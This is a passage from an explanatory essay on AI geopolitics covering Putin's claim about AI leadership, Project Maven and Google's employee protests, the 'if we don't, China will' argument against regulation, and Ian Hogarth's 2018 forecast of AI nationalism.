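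Russia's later experience supports parts of both. Its developers mostly adapt "open-weight" models, whose makers publish the trained system for others to download. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* lists the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek among these models, and describes the results as applications for government and military use. A country far behind in research can therefore get capable software without inventing it. Hardware is harder to get, and the chip sanctions show that leading countries can slow a follower down, though they have not stopped Russia. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, puts Russian AI years behind Western work but describes weapons that Russia has built with smuggled components and used at scale.

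The Industrial Revolution is an impressive precedent for a technical lead turning into political dominance. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2021) pointed out that in 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had roughly a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China six and India less than two. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. So a general-purpose technology can help some societies to dominate others. But this took more than a century, and it benefited a group of rival states. Britain industrialised first and built the largest empire, yet it never ruled Germany or France, which industrialised soon afterwards.

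Even a monopoly on a powerful technology may not be enough to rule the world. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its own. The country was very powerful in those years, but it could not prevent Soviet control of eastern Europe.

Governments may act on Putin's claim even if it is wrong. Horowitz expected a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. States would hurry to keep up if AI spread quickly, or for fear of a gap they could not close if it spread slowly. A rival's progress in software is also much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so each side would tend to assume the worst. He considered the comparison with the space race inexact but thought it could be useful to the United States if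 it pushed officials and companies to act.

### The case from self-improving systems

The best argument for Putin's claim depends on AI that can improve AI. With most technologies, a follower can study what the leader has built and catch up. But if an AI system could do the research needed to build a better one, and that one could do the next round of research faster, a lead of a few months might grow with each round, even over a rival with the same published papers and almost as many chips. The leader could use its systems to design weapons, disable its rivals' networks or expand its economy, and might become too powerful to challenge before anyone else caught up.

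Horowitz gave this possibility one paragraph, since general AI was outside the scope of his article. He agreed that the competition would have a real end point if the first country to build general AI could lock in its economic or military leadership. But he thought it unlikely that the breakthrough would be sudden enough, or any country far enough ahead, for the leader to secure its position before others followed. This is a reasonable guess, but he did not argue for it in detail. Whether he was right depends on how much better systems speed up research, and how much chips, electricity and slow experiments hold it back. It also depends on whether the leader can keep its models from being stolen.

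Specialists still disagree about these questions. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz now directs, includes debate over whether general AI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it mainly spread those capabilities, being first would bring much less control than Putin suggested. The argument from self-improvement is the only version of his claim that the history of railways and aircraft carriers cannot refute. As of 2026, no country has a lead that would confirm it.

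At a Moscow conference in November 2026, Putin recalled his old remark and said that the situation had "changed dramatically", according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). He said that having the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, and that a country also had to reorganise its management, production and public services around it. This is close to what Horowitz argued in 2018, though it also suits Putin, because Russia does not have the latest generation of AI. In the same speech, he complained about the rising cost of the most advanced models and warned that Russia must never be in a position where someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working, as Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported.

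## "If we don't, China will": Project Maven and the case against regulation

Putin's remark was about who would win. In the same years, American officials and executives made a more practical argument to companies and lawmakers who were thinking of holding back: if we don't build this, China will. The argument has four premises.

1. If we abstain, others will still build the technology.
2. The likeliest of them is China.
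3. China's having it first would harm us.
4. Building it ourselves would reduce that harm.

If all four are true, abstaining does little except leave the technology in worse hands. People who used the argument rarely went through the steps. "It" could mean anything from software for watching drone video to a machine able to do any mental work a person can, and "we" could mean a company or a country.

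The argument that someone else will do the work if we don't is older than AI. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but needs work, and hears of a job in a laboratory that researches them. If George turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams doubted that this settled whether George should take the job, because George has a special responsibility for his own actions that he doesn't have for the other chemist's. In 2018, several thousand Google employees made a similar point to their chief executive.

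### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which created the team better known as Project Maven. Work wrote that the military had to "move much faster" in machine learning to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but he did not name China. The team's first task was to help analysts with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS).

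American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's staff planned to have people label objects in sample footage, use the labels to train image-recognition algorithms, and fit the trained algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The software would then detect objects in new footage and alert an analyst. According to a later Department of Defense account, the immediate focus was 38 classes of object, chosen mainly with ISIS in mind. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware.

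The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Project Maven on 6 March 2018, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018). The article reported that employees had begun arguing about the project the week before, after someone shared details on an internal mailing list. Google confirmed the work the same day to Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*. *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project* (Fang, 2018) found that the contract was hard to spot because it ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia. Google played down its role, saying it was supplying its free TensorFlow software, and only for "non-offensive" uses.

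An open letter from Google employees to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appeared in *The New York Times* on 4 April. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the full text and reported about 3,000 signatures. The count later passed 4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

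The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories described Maven as a "customized AI surveillance engine". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once Google had delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with both. They thought the contract would damage the brand and make it harder to hire, at a time when the public already distrusted the company. They also objected on moral grounds, arguing that Google had billions of users who trusted it and that building technology for military surveillance, with "potentially lethal outcomes", was unacceptable.

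They also addressed a version of the first premise. Managers or colleagues had evidently pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. The signatories replied that this made Maven no less risky for Google, and wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." The letter does not mention China. The signatories asked Pichai to cancel the project and announce a policy that Google and its contractors would never build warfare technology.

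Their fears somewhat exceeded what Maven did. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, the algorithms helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets, but did not select the targets or order strikes. A former employee recalled that when colleagues heard the word "drones", they quickly thought of targeted killing. But helping an analyst find a potential target is a step towards a strike, even if a person takes all the later steps, and the signatories had objected to assistance as well as to autonomous weapons.

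Academics backed the employees in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The letter also called on Google to keep users' personal data out of military work. The philosopher Peter Asaro, one of the supporters, asked whether a global company should use its technology to strengthen "one country's military dominance". By then, more than a dozen employees had resigned.

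On Friday 1 June 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not seek another contract after the current one ran out in 2019. Her reasons were mostly about reputation. According to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. The Associated Press (2018) described the contract as an 18-month deal and said Google had not responded to its request for comment.

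Pichai published a set of AI principles six days later. Google would not design weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Casilli (2018), a sociologist who had signed the academics' letter, noted this exception in *An open letter to tell Google*. The principles were narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that the employees had asked for. They may not have ruled out even Maven, since injuring people is not the main purpose of software that sorts video.

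### Google's critics point to Beijing

In December 2017, Google had announced an AI research centre in Beijing, saying that the science of AI had no borders. After the Maven decision, critics used this small centre as their main evidence against the company.

Work had left the Pentagon by then and would soon become a commissioner on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In late June 2018 he told a defence technology conference in Washington that Google had created a moral hazard for itself. It would not help the American military sort drone footage, yet it had opened a laboratory in China, where, he said, the policy of military-civilian integration meant that the armed forces would use whatever the laboratory produced. He also argued that the employees had considered only the deaths Maven might cause, and not the hundreds of Americans, allies or civilians whom better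 video analysis might save from an attack.

General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took the complaint to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 14 March 2019. He said Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then corrected himself and said the benefit was closer to direct. President Trump repeated the charge on Twitter two days later. Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military and was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Pichai visited Trump later that month, and Trump announced that Pichai was totally committed to the US military.

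Peter Thiel went further. He was an early investor in Facebook and a co-founder of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. In a speech in July 2019 he suggested that the FBI and CIA should investigate Google for what he called seemingly treasonous behaviour. In an opinion article in *The New York Times* on 1 August, he argued that AI as it existed was first of all a military technology, because it was good at dull tasks, such as analysing images, that give an army an advantage. He said Google had therefore started giving a military technology to a rival, China, while withdrawing it from the United States. He rejected the defence that science has no borders, because China had put a border around the internet.

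None of the three offered evidence that any specific Google research had reached the Chinese military. Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury secretary, said in July 2019 that he and the president had looked into Google's work in China and found nothing of concern. The critics relied on the integration policy, and they had a point, because a company in Beijing would struggle to refuse the Chinese state. But the policy was an aim, and much of what it would have passed on was already public. Chinese officers could read Google's papers and download TensorFlow without the Beijing centre.

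The complaint about Beijing also does not support the conclusion that Google should work on Maven. It is a charge of inconsistency, which Google could have answered equally well by closing the centre. Thiel had a financial interest in the outcome, and Palantir later took on Maven work.

### A Chinese "Manhattan Project"

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of OpenAI's Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which includes an episode about China. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) led with the investigation's finding that people close to Altman had privately doubted whether they could trust him.

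Beginning in 2017, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a report summarised in Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. The phrase compares work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked how he knew about the project, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, wrote that intelligence agencies had found no evidence of such a project.

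The evidence for this account is decent but not conclusive. It depends on what officials remembered nearly a decade later, and the official who gave the memorable verdict is anonymous. Futurism's gloss, that Altman had "made it all up", goes further than the official's words, since Altman may have believed a rumour. But the New Generation Plan of that year was nothing like a crash programme to build AGI, and no such programme has come to light since.

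Altman had earlier used the same reasoning about Google. In May 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, he emailed Elon Musk to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI. He wrote that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Marantz told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman needed an opponent to stand in for the Nazis in his analogies to the atomic bomb, and that he used China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business.

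The investigation also describes a proposal that OpenAI insiders called the "countries plan". In 2017 Greg Brockman, another of the company's founders, talked about setting governments such as China's and Russia's against each other, perhaps in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Page Hedley, who advised the company on ethics, had suggested an international body to prevent an arms race. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He said every nation would need to fund OpenAI, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Some employees threatened to quit, and the company dropped the plan after some months. OpenAI has since said that the plan was one of many ideas it was considering.

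### Would others build it, and would they be Chinese?

The first premise was true of Maven, because the Pentagon carried on without Google and other contractors supplied the software. Something similar happened in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon. According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), Altman admitted the deal "was definitely rushed" but said he had wanted to calm the dispute between the military and the industry.

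In both cases, however, the replacement was American. If Google turns down a contract, Microsoft, Amazon or Palantir might do the work instead. If one of them can do it about as well, the US military still gets its software and China gains nothing from Google's refusal. One company's decision therefore affects the rivalry with China only if its domestic competitors cannot do the work, and in that case it is not true that others will build the software for the Pentagon anyway.

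Work and Thiel had two possible answers. Google was arguably the best AI company in the world in 2018, so a substitute might have been worse or slower. And if employees at other companies had also refused, the United States might have had no substitute. The second worry was reasonable in June 2018, but by October Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Brad Smith of Microsoft had both said publicly that their companies would keep working for the Pentagon.

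Whether China is the most likely other builder depends on the technology. It clearly was for image recognition, in which Chinese companies were already strong. But that also meant China was going to have software like Maven's whatever Google's employees decided, which makes the condition "if we don't" irrelevant.

There is little evidence, however, that China was racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the idea of such a race powerful but misleading, because Chinese strategy gives priority to long-term development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI+, China's main current programme for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and that the government has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would require. (The article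 is not neutral, since its author also co-wrote a paper critical of the race story.) The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. Beijing also makes its decisions in private, so outsiders cannot rule out a secret programme. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate a claim like Altman's, but hardly a reason to fund the person making it.

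The real Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this argument. The physicists who urged it on the American government in 1939 feared a German bomb, which was sensible given what they knew. By late 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory around that time because the original reason for the project had gone, and almost no one else did the same.

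### Would building it help?

The third premise, that a Chinese lead would harm Americans, is weakest for Maven as it stood in 2018. A Chinese system for picking out trucks in footage of Syria would have done Americans little harm. The premise is much more plausible if Maven was, as Work saw it, a first step towards military AI in general. The United States might one day have to fight China over Taiwan, and it would be at a disadvantage if its analysis were slower and its targeting worse. Dunford and Thiel plainly had this larger contest in mind, but any single contract would have less effect on the outcome of a larger contest.

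The fourth premise holds only if American work leaves the country safer than it would otherwise be. An army whose opponent has better surveillance benefits from improving its own, and this is the most persuasive part of the case for Maven. With more powerful systems, however, trying to take the lead could itself create the danger. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised the United States against a Manhattan Project for AGI. They warned that if the United States tried to gain exclusive control of superintelligent systems, China might retaliate fiercely, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. None of them was dovish on China, and two months earlier Wang had taken out a full-page ad in *The Washington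 Post* telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

### The argument against regulation

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the US Senate on 10 April 2018, less than a week after the Google employees' letter. He was there to answer questions about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, Zuckerberg called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He also said that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas such as face recognition, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules.

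In the same answer, though, Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent before using face recognition. His notes, photographed during the hearing, were blunter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a line he had ready in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, arguing that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

If a Chinese company sold a more accurate face-recognition system, Facebook would lose business, but it is not obvious that Americans would be less safe. Nor is it obvious that they would be safer if Facebook held more scans of their faces. The first two premises are fairly secure in this case, but the third holds only if Facebook's interests and the country's are the same.

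Later opponents of regulation were less restrained. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House that year, and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

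Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He sets aside whether there is a race and argues that deregulation would bring the security its supporters promise only if three assumptions held.

The first is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too fast for that, and cites Stanford University figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads were short at that time. But someone who favors speed could use the same figures to argue against regulation, because a rule that delays American companies by a few months might be enough to lose a two percent lead.

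Abiri also disputes the assumption that rules slow companies down a great deal. He points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, and cites a review that found generally small effects of environmental regulation on competitiveness. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. That research may not apply to an industry in which companies release new models every few months, but it puts the burden of proof on those who claim that any rule is crippling.

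The third assumption is that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Abiri thinks it makes a country less safe over every period he considers, through cyberattacks and disinformation soon, help with biological weapons a few years later, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. One of his examples of a safeguard is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a supplier notices when a customer is assembling a dangerous virus. This rule would apply to the companies that make DNA and would hardly delay AI developers. The same is true of many safety measures, so "If we don't, China will" is not a reason to reject them.

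He is less convincing when he says that all three promises are false. American rules do not bind Chinese developers, some of whom release open-weight models. If a foreign model would help a terrorist make a weapon, restricting American models gives limited protection. In that case, "others will still build it" is a serious argument, though it supports rules shared with other countries as much as it supports having no rules.

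American companies' Chinese rivals also face regulation. China's 2023 measures on generative AI kept strict limits on content and still required companies to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the state. According to Abiri, officials dropped a proposed licensing requirement from the final version, and some scholars believe they wanted to give Chinese firms an advantage. So people in Beijing may be making a similar argument against regulation, with the United States as the rival.

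Even people who accept that China must not win disagree about which policies follow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the limits misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This suggests that people's positions in these debates depend less on the premise about China than on the interests and beliefs they bring to them.

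### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles without its earlier list of things it would not build, which had included promises about weapons and surveillance. James Manyika and his colleague Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI work and had endorsed the 2015 open letter against an AI arms race, gave two main reasons for the change. They said AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that there was now a global competition for leadership in it. They wrote that "democracies should lead", and that companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supported national security. The new principles still included human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

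This was a politer version of what Work and Thiel had told the company in 2018 and 2019, and it did not name China. Like their argument, it did not explain why competition alone required the company to drop its pledge. Democracies can lead in AI while one company declines to make weapons, as American experience since Maven had shown.

Some employees still objected, and in 2026 more than 560 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. That is far fewer than in 2018, though the signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers from Google's DeepMind laboratory. They worried that on classified projects the military could use Google's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without the employees finding out. Google was reportedly close to an agreement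 with the Pentagon at the time.

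## AI nationalism: Ian Hogarth's 2018 forecast of state-led competition

On 13 June 2018, less than two weeks after Google decided to give up Project Maven, the British entrepreneur and AI start-up investor Ian Hogarth published *AI Nationalism*. He had spent nine months presenting versions of the essay to researchers, investors and politicians. He used the Maven dispute as an example of a company and a government wanting different things. Google and its rivals were better at machine learning than any state, but he thought states would soon be forced to act. He expected "a new kind of geopolitics", in which governments build up AI as a national asset, protect it and keep it from others.

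### From faster progress to rival states

Hogarth begins with the pace of research. Machine learning had come close to human accuracy at classifying skin cancers and translating Chinese news stories. AlphaGo had learned from 30 million human moves, while its successor AlphaZero used none and mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Hogarth mistakenly called this "transfer learning". DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained AlphaZero separately on each, so nothing it learned about Go helped it at chess.

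Hogarth expected this progress to destabilise relations between states through the economy, war and science. In the economy, AI would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, but the effects would differ between countries. The car industry made up more than 10 percent of Germany's economy and 4 percent of Britain's, so self-driving cars would matter more to Germany. The seven companies that dominated AI were all American or Chinese, and they paid little tax abroad. Hogarth quoted Kai-Fu Lee's fear that other countries would become economically dependent on the United States or China, and compared this to colonialism. As a small example, he cited Zimbabwe's agreement in March 2018 to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese company, in return for the company's face-recognition technology.

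Hogarth expected AI to improve cyberattacks and cyber defence and to make weapons more autonomous, as in Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. The country that invested earliest might gain military supremacy. He thought science might be the most profound source of instability, because more general AI would speed up research. The leading state might, for example, be the first to build a working fusion reactor.

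Hogarth said he was describing extreme cases. He did not explain why the leader's advantage would last, which is also the main gap in Putin's remark. He expected governments to act because they had quickly become the main actors in nuclear technology and oil. In 2018 the United States still held 6,800 warheads and 695 million barrels in its petroleum reserve. The Manhattan Project grew from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years.

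Hogarth also reported evidence against a purely national view. American investors had backed 20 deals in Chinese AI start-ups in 2017, up from five the year before, and Naspers, a foreign company, owned a third of Tencent. He replied, with little supporting argument, that the instability would be dramatic enough to make states put their own citizens first.

### What he forecast

Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most common to the rarest:

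- fund research and universities;
- set standards and regulations that suit domestic needs and companies;
- subsidise venture capital;
- invest directly in key companies;
- become an important customer of national companies;
- block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies;
- block foreign investment in them;
- block their partnerships with foreign companies;
- nationalise them.

Hogarth expected governments to use the later, rarer items much more often within a few years. He predicted that politicians would begin to ask whether to block, or even reverse, foreign purchases of important start-ups.

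Hogarth also predicted that AI would become the most important area of government policy. He expected states to compete for talent, because he guessed that only about 700 people in the world could contribute to the most advanced research. He thought laboratories would probably stop publishing some important work to keep it from malicious actors. He predicted that the American government would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because it would care more for now about its position against China. As evidence, he quoted the note on breaking up Facebook that Mark Zuckerberg had taken to the Senate. He also thought the race could speed up AI and bring general AI closer.

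Hogarth put China "way out ahead of everyone else" in national strategy, partly because protectionism had already given it internet companies that could rival America's. China's weakness was semiconductors. It was importing $260 billion worth of chips and related products a year, more than it spent on oil, and he expected this to make Taiwan and Korea more dangerous places. But his nine policies did not include a ban on selling chips to a rival.

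### Britain and DeepMind

Hogarth wrote the essay partly because he thought Britain was getting its AI strategy wrong. DeepMind, which he considered arguably the most important AI laboratory in the world, was in London, but Google had bought it in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale and whether it should now buy DeepMind back.

Neither main party wanted to discuss this. Conservative members of parliament told Hogarth about British Leyland, a carmaker the state had rescued in the 1970s and failed to revive. Labour's leaders wanted to nationalise railways and water companies and had little interest in DeepMind.

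Hogarth's own evidence does not clearly favour blocking Google's purchase of DeepMind. He called Google an excellent parent company that had paid for computing power and staff, and he estimated that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018, before it had any revenue. Investors in 2014 would probably have refused. If the government had stopped the sale without providing that money, Britain might have kept a much less important laboratory. Even so, Hogarth believed that Britain and the world would be better off if DeepMind were independent.

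### AI as a global public good

Hogarth disliked nationalism. He borrowed George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which defends a way of life, and nationalism, which wants power over others. He hoped AI would eventually be a global public good, like GPS or the English language, under a non-profit organisation resembling "some kind of cross between Wikipedia, and The UN". Until then he favoured a defensive "AI patriotism" for countries such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, because he thought stronger small states would make a cooperative outcome more likely.

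They might not, because a country that has paid for its own AI industry has one more interest to defend in any negotiation. GPS is also an awkward example, since the American military built and controls it, and the European Union and China launched their own satellites partly to avoid depending on it. Hogarth saw OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in the right direction. Nine months after his essay, OpenAI set up a for-profit company, and in July 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft.

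### Telling AI nationalism from its neighbours

Several of Hogarth's nine policies are ordinary industrial policy, in which a government uses grants, training or its own purchases to help a domestic industry. France, for example, can train more engineers without taking anything from Germany. A policy is nationalist when it tries to keep ownership, technology or people out of foreign hands. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction, reserving "AI nationalism" for policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, "with or without direct intent". The last phrase makes the category rather wide, since a privacy law that restricts data exports could qualify even if it was not aimed at foreign AI.

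Technological sovereignty, which Putin wanted for Russia, protects a country from a foreign supplier who might raise the price or cut off the service. A country can pursue it without excluding anyone, by buying from several suppliers or using open-source software. An arms race in the strict sense is military, but Hogarth used the phrase mostly as a figure of speech for competition in which a country's gains depend partly on being stronger than its rivals. He counted autonomous weapons and cyberattack as a smaller, literal arms race within that competition.

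President Emmanuel Macron presented France's AI strategy in Paris on 29 March 2018, promising €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. It drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Villani (2018) warned that the countries leading in AI would capture much of the value of the systems they transformed and also control those systems, threatening everyone else's independence. He complained that European companies, convinced they had already lost the race, were giving in to the American giants. The Villani mission's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018) said that France and Europe did not necessarily need a "European Google" and should invent their own model, beginning with shared data. The mission also wanted the French public sector to use its purchases, worth nearly €70 billion a year, to support European industries.

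Most of the spending was industrial policy. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press dossier dated 28 November, describes a network of research institutes, a plan to double the number of new AI doctorates from 250 to 500 a year, and a supercomputer with more than a thousand specialised chips. The government also welcomed new or larger laboratories from foreign companies, including Google, DeepMind and Samsung, and accepted $3 million from Facebook towards computing power. It was working with Canada on an international panel of experts, modelled on the one for climate change.

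France pursued the nationalist part of its policy through controls on foreign investment. In January 2018 the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, announced that foreign investors would need government approval to invest in AI and data storage. He said that an open market "does not mean pillaging our technologies", according to Agence Europe's *France extends its controls on foreign investments in strategic sectors to digital*. The French Ministry of the Economy and Finance, in *Foreign investment in sectors for the future now to be subject to prior authorization* (2018), added that public funds would protect promising French companies from hostile takeovers, and that China and the United States had long protected theirs. Jones Day's *Foreign Investment in France* (2018) dates the decree to 29 November, the day after the ministry praised the foreign laboratories in its dossier. Welcoming these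 laboratories is compatible with restricting investment, because a foreign company that opens a laboratory in Paris brings in expertise that a foreign buyer of a French start-up may take away.

AlphaGo's victory in Seoul helped prompt South Korea to start an $863 million AI programme in 2016, which the government expanded to $2.2 billion in May 2018. Hogarth mentions six new institutes, a $1 billion fund for AI chips and the goal of joining the world's top four by 2022. He counted the plan as an event in the arms race, but nothing in his description excludes foreigners or concerns weapons. He was describing an industrial policy whose goal, a national rank, was framed as a race.

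### Allies and critics of the term

The phrase caught on quickly, helped by people who already knew the argument. Matt Clifford called it "the next big idea in geopolitics" in *AI nationalism*, a newsletter written the same week. He was interested in "AI client states", countries that lack their own AI and depend on a country that has it. His assessment was not independent, since Hogarth had thanked him in the essay for his comments.

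The Next Web's *Expert predicts ‘AI nationalism’ will change geopolitical landscape* (2018) missed the warning almost entirely. It credited the American and Chinese lead to nationalism, which it contrasted with wasting time discussing the dangers of AI at the United Nations. By April 2019 the term "AI nationalism" had reached the New Statesman, which mentioned it alongside the national strategies of Canada, France and India. The Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are Ahead* called 2018 a turning point, after which politicians and soldiers worried less about robots taking jobs and more about rival states.

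Kerry McInerney made the most thorough objection in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*. She argued that talk of an AI race with China draws on the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of Asian people as a threat to civilisation. On this view, the rhetoric turns a policy dispute into a clash of civilisations, which compromise cannot settle because each side objects to what the other is. She did not defend the Chinese government, and she condemned its persecution of the Uyghurs. Her evidence is stronger for official American language, such as a 2021 report that called the competition a contest of values, than for Hogarth, who had lived in China and whose main example was an American company's purchase of a British one. She also wanted critics to look beyond the arms race to how states use AI to police their borders.

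### The forecasts by 2026

As early as December 2020, BusinessLIVE's *Robot nationalism has arrived and SA will have to plug in too* described Hogarth's prediction as starting to come true. It cited American research spending, including a bill to give the National Science Foundation $100 billion over five years. This was weak evidence, since governments had funded research long before 2018. Better evidence of support for national companies came in August 2025, when the United States government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Hogarth had put this kind of direct investment in the middle of his list.

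Hogarth's forecast that states might reverse takeovers has held up best. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in China, for about $2 billion. Manus had closed its Chinese offices that July and moved to Singapore, but the Chinese government still prohibited the deal on 27 April 2026, as Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* adds that the sale had already closed and that Meta was using Manus's technology in its products. In August, Manus announced that it would soon be independent again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

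Hogarth expected states to attract talent, and many have tried. He did not foresee that a government might keep talent at home by restricting travel. The Decoder reported that the Chinese authorities stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China in March 2026.

Hogarth was right that chips would be the point of conflict, but he didn't foresee the form the conflict would take. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. These restrictions are probably the most important nationalist measure of the period, because they were meant to slow a rival down, not only to protect domestic companies.

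Research did become less open, though not everywhere. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition as well as safety. Hogarth had expected safety to be the main reason for secrecy. He also did not foresee how many companies, several of them Chinese, would release powerful models for anyone to download.

Hogarth's antitrust forecast failed. Despite rivalry with China, the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. Hogarth had qualified the forecast with "for now", however, and it held for the first two years. AI did not become the most important area of policy, and it barely figured in the British and American elections of 2024. No major government has nationalised a leading AI company.

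The "sovereign AI" programmes are harder to judge. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* describes AI sovereignty as a nation developing AI for its people, by its people and within its borders. France has pursued something looser. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces France's preference for open innovation back to at least 2018 and points to Mistral, a French start-up that publishes many of its models. Shortly before a February 2025 summit in Paris, Macron complained that Europe was "not in the race today" (Ataman and Quest, *Europe ‘not in the AI race today,’ French President Macron says*). On the summit's opening day he declared that France was in the race, DW reported.

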